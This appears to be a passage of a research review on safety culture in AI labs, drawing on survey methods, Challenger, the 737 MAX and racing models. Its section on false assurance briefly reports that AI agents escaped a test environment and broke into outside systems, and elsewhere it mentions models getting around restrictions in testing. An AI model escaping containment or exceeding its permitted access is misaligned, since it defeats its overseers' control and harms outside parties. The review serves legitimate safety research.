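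*Safety culture and power* (Tear and Reader, 2018) examined power distance in answers from 13,573 staff at 21 national providers. Managers saw safety culture more favourably than frontline staff did, and staff in countries with high power distance saw it less favourably. The gap between managers and those below them was also wider in those countries. This fits the table above, but the three studies should not count as independent confirmations, because they come from overlapping groups of researchers surveying the same industry, and the last two samples are so close in size that they probably contain many of the same people.

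### Thousands of people, but only 21 countries

The air traffic correlations look more certain than they are. Everyone in a country has the same uncertainty avoidance score, so Reader and colleagues had only 17 values of it for their 6,407 people, and Noort and colleagues had 21 for their 13,616. Another thousand questionnaires from one country would improve the estimate of that country's average safety culture score, but would add no evidence about whether countries with high uncertainty avoidance tend to have worse safety cultures.

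The small number of countries mostly affects the margin of error. If differences between countries made up a quarter of the variation in people's scores for incident reporting, the correlation of −0.40 across individuals would correspond to −0.80 across country averages, because averaging removes the differences between colleagues. With 17 countries, the usual 95% range around −0.80 is about −0.52 to −0.93, whereas with 6,407 countries it would be −0.79 to −0.81. The link could well be strong, but its size is known much less precisely than one would expect from the number of questionnaires.

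Even 17 is too high a count of separate tests, because neighbouring countries share much of their history, wealth and law. Each country also had only one provider, so the studies cannot separate the effects of national culture from those of the air traffic service's management, funding and staffing. If a provider in a country with high uncertainty avoidance were badly run, its results would look like an effect of national culture.

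### Why workers and countries can point in opposite directions

Mohamed and colleagues measured the attitudes of individual construction workers in Pakistan and found what looks like the reverse of the air traffic result. Workers with higher uncertainty avoidance were more aware of safety, believed in it more strongly, and were more likely to refuse to carry on in risky situations. Solomon and Esmaeili (2021) summarise the study in *Examining the Relationship between Mindfulness, Personality, and National Culture for Construction Safety*.

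Both results can be true at once. For example, three workers in each of two countries might each have one score for anxiety about uncertainty and another for willingness to report mistakes.

| Country | Workers' anxiety | Workers' reporting | Average anxiety | Average reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |

Within each country, one extra point of anxiety comes with one extra point of reporting, a perfect positive correlation. But workers in country B are more anxious on average and report much less, so pooling all six workers gives a correlation of −0.63.

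Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. In both countries, calm people report mistakes least, but a manager who saw only the two averages might decide that anxious people do not report mistakes and start hiring calm ones. Something else must explain the difference between the countries, such as a law in country B that allows people who admit mistakes to be prosecuted.

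Hofstede built his scores to compare countries, so using them to predict what one employee will do commits this fallacy. OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's online encyclopaedia, calls this the "passport approach" and warns that it leads to false conclusions. Inferring from individuals to countries is also a fallacy, so the Pakistani workers' answers do not show that a country with high uncertainty avoidance will have safer building sites.

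The two lines of research may also disagree simply because they measured different things. A builder who refuses to climb an unsafe scaffold protects himself, while an air traffic controller who reports her own error protects other people and may get into trouble for it. Someone who dislikes uncertainty could well refuse the scaffold but avoid reporting the error. Most of the safety decisions that matter at an AI lab look more like the controller's.

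### When the same answer means different things

Comparisons between groups also depend on whether people in each group understand and use the questionnaire in the same way. Researchers call this measurement invariance, or measurement equivalence. *The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines* (Xu, Payne and Bergman, 2018) describes three levels of it, each requiring the one before.

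Configural invariance means that the statements fall into the same groups for everyone. If American engineers treat "my manager supports me" as part of safety, and Japanese engineers treat it as part of general courtesy, the questionnaire lacks even this. The other two levels are easier to explain with a simple model of how someone answers a statement:

answer = a + b × (true climate) + random error

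Metric invariance means that b is the same in every group, so a real improvement of a given size raises the average answer by the same amount in each. If b is 0.5 in one office and 0.25 in another, a two-point improvement in the true climate raises the average answer by one point in the first office and half a point in the second.

Scalar invariance means that a is the same across groups too. Suppose two offices both have a true climate of 4 and a b of 0.5, but a is 1.5 in the first and 2 in the second, because people there think it rude to give low marks. The first office will average 3.5 and the second 4. A board would wrongly conclude that the second office has a better safety climate. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that a difference between two groups' averages can be interpreted only if all three levels of invariance hold.

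Researchers tested whether a measure works the same way across different groups, a property called invariance, using answers from 8,790 employees of one chemical company at 76 sites in 19 countries. They compared employees by nationality, the language they answered in, rank, permanent or temporary status, and work surroundings. They found that divisions like these could prevent invariance, which would rule out comparisons between the groups. An AI lab that compares its researchers with its contractors, or its managers with other staff, therefore can't assume it has avoided this problem just because everyone works in the same building.

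Several things can distort the answers. People in some cultures choose the ends of a scale more often, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. People also judge their workplace against others they know, as the European hospital nurses may have done when they rated their staffing.

Reader and colleagues tested invariance in their air traffic survey, with mixed results. They divided their sample into eight groups, managers and operational staff in each of four regions, and required the model to treat the groups as increasingly alike. At each step they measured how well the model fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit. They planned to accept a step if the index fell by less than 0.01. Requiring b to be equal lowered it by 0.011 and then by 0.008, and they accepted both falls. Requiring a to be equal lowered it by 0.152, a clear failure. When they required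 this only of managers, the index fell by 0.015, which was borderline.

The way the team set up the model, that step could fail if staff in different regions used the scale differently or if their safety cultures really differed, so the test can't show how much of the gap between northern and southern controllers is real. Reader and colleagues concluded that safety culture "can be measured and compared in different countries". That seems reasonable for the structure of the questionnaire and roughly right for managers, but too strong for the average scores of operational staff.

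The wording of the questionnaire adds to the doubt, because 17 of the 19 statements are favourable and a person who agrees with everything will seem to work in an excellent safety culture. The team did check for a habit of agreeing, and region accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that habit. But with so few unfavourable statements, it is difficult to tell whether a high score reflects a good safety culture or a tendency to agree.

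### What happens to country scores in software teams

Software companies are closer to AI labs than air traffic control is. Neumann, Schmid and Baumann (2024), in *What You Use is What You Get*, gave a questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions to software teams at two companies in Germany and two in Japan. Nearly 70 people answered. The table compares each company's score with Hofstede's score for its country on the three dimensions where the Japanese teams differed most from the national figures. Long-term orientation means preferring future benefits to immediate ones, and "masculinity" is Hofstede's name for valuing competition and achievement over cooperation.

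| Dimension | Germany | German companies | Japan | Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance | 65 | 44 and 29 | 92 | 63 and 64 |
| Long-term orientation | 57 | 31 and 27 | 88 | 36 and 38 |
| Masculinity | 66 | 61 and 48 | 95 | 40 and 49 |

Neumann and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the people they study rather than take their values from a national table. The teams in their study differed from their countries. The Japanese teams, for example, had almost the same uncertainty avoidance as Germany as a whole. Neumann and colleagues suspect that the differences came from who works in this kind of software development, which rewards trying things out and changing plans often.

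The figures also give some support to Hofstede, who claimed to measure differences between matched groups. The Japanese companies averaged 27 points more than the German ones on uncertainty avoidance, exactly the gap between the two countries in his data. With four companies this may be luck, and the other two dimensions did not match his data. The gap in long-term orientation was 8 points instead of 31, and the German companies scored higher than the Japanese ones on masculinity, the opposite of the national pattern.

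*Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (Lambiase, Catolino and colleagues, 2024), a study of 188 software engineers, also measured each person's values directly, because national scores miss the large differences between people in the same country. Even then, cultural values made no significant difference to what led engineers to adopt AI tools. Adopting a useful tool is very different from reporting a safety problem, so this result is only a small reason to doubt that culture matters inside AI labs, but it is a reason not to assume that it must.

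### What is different about an AI lab

Some of the older research should carry over to AI companies. Managers who ignore warnings will presumably discourage staff from giving them there too. The best argument for transfer is that the same themes, especially management commitment and fair treatment of people who report problems, have proved useful in industries as different as chemicals, nuclear power and air traffic control. But there are several reasons to doubt that the numbers would carry over.

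Workers who ignore safety on a building site may injure themselves, and much of the research on safety climate tests its questionnaires against those injuries. A model is unlikely to injure an AI lab's staff at their desks. The harm would fall mainly on users, victims of a cyberattack, or people who have never heard of the company, so questions about how staff protect themselves and their workmates would measure the wrong thing. Air traffic control and nuclear power are better guides because most of the people at risk there are also outsiders, though air traffic controllers at least know which aircraft they are responsible for.

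Labs also hire from an unusual group, and staff choose which lab to join, so a team's values may differ from the national average. Neumann and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can be large even in ordinary software companies. Most of the air traffic staff were nationals of the country they worked in, so it made some sense to give them that country's score. A lab in San Francisco may have a team with members from China, India, France and Canada. Giving them all the American score would be a guess, and averaging their home countries' scores would be no better.

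Changes in staff can also shift a lab's average survey score, which is a less obvious problem. Suppose a lab's 500 employees rate its safety climate at 3 out of 5. Over the next year the lab hires another 500 people, who are still enthusiastic and rate it at 4. The average rises to 3.5, although nobody has changed their mind and the lab is no safer. The average can also rise because worried employees leave. To tell these changes from real ones, a survey would have to follow the same people over time and include those who leave.

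There are also too few labs to test reliably whether safety culture is related to performance. The American nuclear survey could compare 63 sites. With only the five labs named at the start as examples, a correlation between safety culture and some measure of performance would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Almost no correlations in research on organisations are that strong. Researchers could get more cases by comparing teams within labs, but teams in one company share a chief executive, a budget and a launch schedule, which probably matter most.

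The last difficulty is checking whether a lab's score predicts accidents, because AI labs have no agreed way to record them. Nuclear plants record emergency shutdowns in much the same way as each other, and chemical plants record leaks. But one AI lab might count every case in which a model got around a restriction during testing, while another counts only those that affected a customer. The first would look more dangerous because it kept more thorough records. Until labs count the same things, researchers can test whether a questionnaire gives consistent answers, but not whether a lab with a better score is safer.

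### American, Chinese and European labs

People often use culture to explain differences between labs in different countries, but comparing one lab with another cannot separate culture from the other things that differ between them. Suppose a survey found that staff at a Chinese lab were less willing to challenge their managers than staff at an American one. The cause could be power distance, but it could also be employment law, the risk of trouble with the government, the company's ownership or age, or how literally the translator rendered "challenge".

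Research in older industries shows how much these other factors can matter. Reader and colleagues cite a study of a joint construction project on which Danish workers lost time to injuries at four times the rate of Swedish workers, although the two countries are culturally close. The researchers attributed part of the difference to safety legislation, job security, training and attitudes. Ownership can also matter within a single country. Arooj and colleagues found different patterns of answers among staff at multinational and local power companies in Pakistan. Staff at local companies rated their managers better than they rated their fellow workers, which the researchers attributed to fear of retaliation.

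Better comparisons would hold some of these factors constant. A lab with offices in London and San Francisco has one owner and one safety framework, so differences between the offices cannot come from either. They could still come from local law, or from which teams work where. Reader and colleagues recommend this kind of study within a multinational organisation headquartered in one country. Comparing several labs in the same city would hold the law roughly constant. Researchers could also survey the same lab before and after a new law takes effect, ideally alongside a lab the law does not cover.

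Some labs are owned in one country and based in another, which helps a little in separating the effects of ownership and location. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. If its staff answered more like those of other American-owned labs than like those of other British technology companies, that would suggest that ownership matters more than location, but only weakly, because there are so few labs. Claims that American, Chinese or European labs are safer because of their national cultures go well beyond what these methods can support.

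### What a questionnaire for AI labs would need

The air traffic questionnaire is a good model for how to develop one for AI companies, if not for what it should contain. Reader and colleagues started from interviews, focus groups and reports of real incidents, tried an early version at four providers, and dropped the statements that did not work, leaving 19 of the original 36. They note that generic questionnaires developed in Western countries have sometimes worked badly elsewhere, and they credit their better results partly to building theirs for one industry.

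A version for AI labs should start with the people who train models, test them, secure them and sell them, because each group sees different problems. Designers could then ask a few members of each group to think aloud while reading a draft. An engineer who reads "safety" may think of offensive answers, while a colleague thinks of stolen model files.

Survey items should mostly be about recent events that staff could have seen themselves. When people rate the statement "We have enough time for testing", they tend to compare their lab with whatever they are used to. Loyalty is less likely to affect their answers to "How many working days did your team have to test the last model before launch?", and someone can check those answers against the records. Other questions could cover whether a test result changed a launch plan in the past six months, or what happened to the last person who reported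 a missed step. About half of the statements that staff are asked to agree or disagree with should be unfavourable.

Researchers would have to test invariance across companies, job types, ranks and languages before comparing labs. If only the first two levels of invariance held, a lab could still track changes in one group over time, provided the group's membership stayed roughly the same, but ranking labs would be unjustified. The labs would also have to agree on a common list of failures so that researchers could test the questionnaire against it in each lab and team.

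Publishing the results would also be a problem. Reader and colleagues withheld the names of their 17 countries because they feared that a poor score would bring political pressure, and that managers would respond by hiding problems or encouraging staff to give good answers. With only five labs, anonymity would be very hard to preserve, because people in the industry would recognise even "a large lab in London". An outside body could keep the detailed answers private and publish only which labs took part and which problems several of them shared. That would make honest answers more likely, but the public would learn much less about any particular company.

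## How do careful organisations become less careful?

Surveys rarely show how an organisation came, over several years, to take risks it would once have refused. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from disasters, because official inquiries can force an organisation to open its records. One of the best documented is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance to explain the disaster.

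### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes "an incremental descent into poor judgment" at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, which repeatedly went through the same sequence. Engineers at first treated damage to a shuttle joint as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much erosion, and reclassified it as an "acceptable risk". The shuttle's safe return then became a precedent. When the engineers later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

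The warning signs were hard to read at the time. Engineers might find damage, make a repair and then see several flights with no damage. Some damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers came to see it as routine.

In December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after the first ring in one joint failed during a flight and the second eroded, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six launches in a row. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

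Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review, not a halt, and that a waiver was the signed record of that review. Mulloy had followed the procedure, although members of the Challenger commission thought the waivers broke the rules. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had kept its own rules would have passed the agency.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first ring. Thiokol's engineers thought cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint. On the evening of 27 January they raised this with NASA's managers in a telephone conference that lasted more than two hours.

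Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy rejected his reasoning. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not put a number on his concern when asked. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation.

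Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers returned to the call and recommended launching. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His team looked for proof that the motor would fail but could not find any.

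This reversal decided the outcome. Suppose the evidence was compatible with any risk of disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Neither side could then prove its case, so on the same evidence the shuttle would wait if the people who wanted to launch had to prove that the risk was small, and fly if the people who wanted to wait had to prove that it was large. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out how hard it was for the engineers to prove that the seals would fail. Five of the seals held even on the day of the launch, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. When an AI lab's evaluations give ambiguous results, it faces the same choice between releasing the model unless the tests show danger and releasing it only if they show safety.

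Mulloy's position had some basis. An O-ring had sealed quickly enough in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He also objected to creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. But at the usual 95% confidence level, 24 successes are compatible with a failure risk of up to about 12% per launch, and none of those flights had launched in such cold weather. Hardy was reassured by the second O-ring, although NASA had officially stopped counting on it as a backup in 1982.

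The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The two most senior officials in the chain of approval never heard about the argument.

Vaughan at first accepted the Commission's view that managers had knowingly taken a chance to keep to the schedule. She abandoned it in the 13th month of her research, when she found that actions she had thought broke NASA's rules had followed them. She also found that the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted erosion. The Commission had heard testimony from only seven of the 15 working engineers on the call, and all seven had opposed the launch. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct", by people conforming to their organisation's standards.

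Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point about the night before the launch, when some engineers recognised the danger and said so, but people with more authority overruled them. Vaughan's explanation works better for the preceding years, when, according to the records, managers and engineers agreed. It also helps explain why NASA's managers demanded so much proof, though it doesn't show that they had no choice.

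### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI labs are prone to the same drift. It identifies four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. It uses *Challenger* to illustrate the first two. One of Vaughan's interviews shows how production pressure can work without anyone giving a reckless order. A booster manager told her he spent far more time on parachutes than on seals because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings".

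Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening because their instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. By this account, staff had for years handled minor faults with informal workarounds that they did not report or analyse. The official procedures gradually stopped matching how people ran the plant, and nobody with the authority to act understood the whole situation.

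NASA is arguably a clearer case of structural secrecy. Vaughan found that the lowest level of review involved thick packets of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top level these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, which left out the doubts raised lower down.

Barkett and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX as an example of the erosion of oversight. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both times, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. Boeing had chosen to modify the old 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines costly simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable.

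The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. These employees answered to the FAA for their findings while working for the company that needed its approval. Delegation is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, but a regulator that delegates too much may lose the ability to check the work. Barkett and colleagues write that trust built up over decades had replaced independent verification, and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns.

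The 737 MAX also involved false assurance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from older disasters, describes how Boeing argued that MCAS, a flight-control system, had worked well on a military tanker. But the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

Barkett and colleagues claim that AI labs are worse off because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the historical cases now appear together. Their own cases contradict this. Boeing faced both production pressure and weak oversight, and Vaughan argued that no single factor could explain *Challenger*.

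### Which claims about AI labs have evidence behind them?

Barkett and colleagues argue that competition creates production pressure, which leads labs to treat safety work as friction, and that the burden of proof has shifted to those urging caution, as it did at NASA. The pressure is plausible, but three of the four works they cite for the shift in the burden of proof date from 2018 or earlier, before the current race to release chatbots, so those three cannot show how today's labs approve a launch. Evidence of that would have to come from records of release decisions or testimony from people who took part in them.

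Their claim about false assurance is that evaluations miss dangerous behaviour, and that labs nevertheless treat good scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. The first part has good support, including OpenAI's own report that its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. But that report does not by itself show that earlier successes had made the company less careful.

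Some safety researchers who left labs said publicly that their employers put products first. Their first-hand testimony deserves weight as evidence of what they believed. It has been cited as evidence of structural secrecy, but it fits production pressure better. One of them, Jan Leike, was OpenAI's head of alignment, so the company's leaders had presumably heard his concerns.

The claim about oversight is the best supported, because anyone can check much of it in published documents. Labs write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied. But "erosion" is a misleading word for this. The FAA had an established certification system and came to rely on Boeing to carry it out. American AI labs never had an equivalent regulator whose independence could erode, so oversight has to be built from scratch.

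### When cutting safety is a rational choice

NASA's managers believed that the launch was safe. A company might instead cut safety knowingly, because a rival will win if it doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

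Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know these figures. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so if it chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.2.

The follower has to decide whether overtaking is worth the risk. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds times what that success is worth to the follower. If it overtakes, it can expect almost s − 0.2, its own chance of success. It will stay behind as long as

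s(1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2, or s ≤ 0.2/e

The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its margin divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The chance of disaster would then be just over 60%, compared with 40% if the leader could have stayed ahead with its safety at 0.6.

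The table gives the probability of disaster for different margins and levels of enmity.

| Leader's margin | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A team with a large lead can give up some of it to work more safely. More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. In a model where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows its own and the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

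Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can also add to the danger. When neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, the 67% risk falls to 50%. This complicates the case for openness, because an outside assessor who publishes how capable each lab's models are might intensify the race. But the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, and a report on whether a lab keeps its safety promises would reveal much less about who is ahead.

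The percentages follow from the scales chosen for the model and are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no regulators. Real labs release many AI systems, and the company in second place can still sell its product. The model is useful mainly for showing that careful people could end up in a dangerous race without anyone being deceived or reckless.

The difference between drift and racing matters for outside audits. An auditor might have helped NASA by pointing out how far its standards had slipped. A lab that has knowingly cut its testing to keep up with a rival would learn nothing from an auditor who told it so. It would need a rule that binds its rivals too, or a reason to trust them.

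### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Charles Perrow, another American sociologist, thought that some systems will produce disasters even if the people who run them are careful. According to his normal accident theory, this happens when a system is both complex, so that its parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Three Mile Island was his leading example. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that most people read the accident his way, and they present their own reading as complementary.

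Karlene Roberts and other researchers were more hopeful. They studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, these organisations investigate small irregularities before they become large, value maintenance as well as innovation, and have people check one another's work. They share responsibility for safety widely but make clear who decides.

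High-reliability researchers and Perrow disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous design. For example, high-reliability researchers see backup systems as a way to catch errors, while Perrow argues that they also add complexity and can make people overconfident. Challenger's second O-ring somewhat supports Perrow's view, because it reassured managers who should have worried about the first.

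Accident records can't easily settle the dispute. If an organisation has gone 20 years without a disaster, one side can credit its good habits and the other can say it has been lucky so far. NASA had formal, adversarial reviews at four levels and still lost *Challenger*. A defender of high-reliability research could answer that such organisations are supposed to treat small irregularities as warnings, and that NASA had stopped doing so. That may be right, but if every failure is taken to show that the organisation was not really reliable, no failure can count as evidence against the theory.

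Perrow's argument is a reason for AI labs to change their systems as well as their staff. An AI agent that can act on many computers within seconds leaves little time to correct a mistake. Limiting what the agent can reach, or making it wait for approval, would loosen the coupling whatever the lab's safety culture.

### Culture cannot be installed

Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers tend to treat culture as another component, something like an operating system that an organisation can install. The sociologist Susan Silbey made the same criticism in 2009. A lab can run a training course or appoint an official critic, but neither will reduce risk by a predictable amount. In experiments on group decisions, an assigned devil's advocate has had little effect when the others knew it was an exercise.

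Their more useful point is that being allowed to object does not guarantee that the objection will change the decision. A good culture may let a junior pilot override a senior one, but the override will hold only if the airline has already decided to accept the cost of a cancelled flight. Thiokol's engineers were free to object and did so at length, but nothing obliged their managers to treat the objection as decisive. To avoid this, a lab could decide before testing begins which results will stop a launch.

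Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that a model move to each new stage of release only when there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the power to halt a release be kept separate from the power to approve one. Labs can adopt such rules, but NASA had plenty of rules too, and its reviewers still came to judge it safe to fly with damaged seals. The rules would help most where people still treat a bad result as a reason to stop.

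### What disasters cannot show

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases for the detailed records, which exist because each case ended in disaster. They admit that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have a disaster, and investigators find that nine of the ten had drifted into less careful practices. If 900 of the 1,000 had drifted, drift made no difference, because the risk was 1% with or without it. If only 100 had drifted, their risk was 9%, about 80 times that of the others. Investigators who study only the disasters cannot tell which is true, because they would see the same nine cases either way.

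Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the engineering charts for the shuttle's boosters. But the Commission had looked only at the boosters' charts, and Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts throughout the programme. More than 700 parts were in the same danger category as the boosters. An inspector in 1985 who treated the phrase as a warning would have flagged a great many parts besides the boosters. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of drift in every industry it covered. If drift is that common, an auditor who found it in an AI lab would learn little about how close the lab was to disaster.

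In 1996 Vaughan warned that the pressures that led to the *Challenger* accident had returned to NASA, and in 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth. She attributes both accidents to the same causes. This one forecast is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it gave no date, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

AI labs differ from the older organisations in ways that weaken the comparison. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign at all. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI labs also talk about their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They argue that awareness is not enough if the pressures remain, but they have no direct test of this.

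They write that "consistency is not proof". A lab that rewrites its safety framework might be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose checking whether its revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time, which would suggest falling standards. Researchers could check this against published versions of the frameworks.

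A rival's launch can bring new safety information as well as competitive pressure, so researchers would need to be careful when interpreting changes a lab makes afterwards. Suppose a lab drops a safety test a week after a competitor releases a similar model without harm. The lab could be giving in to pressure, or it could have learned that the test was unnecessary. Researchers would have to ask what evidence the lab had when it made the change, and whether it has ever made a test stricter after a rival's launch.

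## What have studies of AI companies found?

Some researchers interview or survey staff at AI companies, so they learn what happens inside mainly from people who agreed to talk. Others grade companies from published documents, which lets them compare many companies but makes them depend on what each chose to publish. Researchers have rarely studied decisions such as dropping a safety test. To learn why a company made one, they would have to question the people who made it or read what those people wrote about it.

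### The people in charge of ethics

Most research inside companies concerns "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products. Much of this research predates the current competition between labs. Interviewees usually worried about biased or opaque products, not about models that might help someone build a weapon.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. These staff had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that the most talented people should decide, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. These beliefs come close to Schein's deepest level of culture, because people in the industry seldom question them.

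Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that dealt with ethical problems mainly after bad publicity or other outside pressure.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that the ethics workers they interviewed struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. The results of ethics work were hard to quantify, while the companies rewarded people for meeting numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships the ethics workers depended on. These conditions often made it personally risky to raise an ethical problem.

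Launches and reorganisations probably cause the same trouble at AI labs. The problem with numbers may be smaller, because evaluations of dangerous capabilities produce scores, but scores won't help an employee with a concern that no evaluation covers.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of these studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. That count doesn't measure how many companies have this problem. Many of the people interviewed also work on responsible AI themselves, which may bias their answers, since few specialists in any field think their department gets enough support.

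The review also found improvement. In studies from before about 2023, tests for unfair treatment of different groups often began with one concerned employee or a chance conversation. One study found that companies had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. More recent studies describe specialist roles, regular tests and required documents. The researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, so a change of staff cannot explain her results. The practitioners thought people in the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

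More procedures do not necessarily lead to more careful decisions. Research on finance, human resources and healthcare found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. In another study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An AI lab would be doing something similar if it ran twenty evaluations and put only the reassuring ones in the system card.

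Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and found that interviews were by far the most common method. Interviews were used in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, while only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Most of this research therefore shows what staff say happens. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia, so the studies reveal little about Chinese companies. The nine reviewers were well informed but not outsiders, since all had published studies of this kind and five worked at Microsoft Research.

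### Studies closer to the labs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community, a network of researchers and campaigners from which labs recruit some of their safety staff. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their work as an ethnography, a close observational study of a group. They observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found that the community was close-knit, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had great influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which people with the same assumptions fail to challenge one another.

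Outside assessors who come from the same community as a lab's safety staff may share the assumptions they are supposed to question. But Ahmed and colleagues studied a community rather than a company, so their work cannot show how the community's members behave when their employer wants to launch a product.

A more recent interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), did include lab staff. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, seven worked at labs and four had left them. The interviews were about a future in which AI systems do AI research, not about safety culture, but some answers concern how labs decide what to release.

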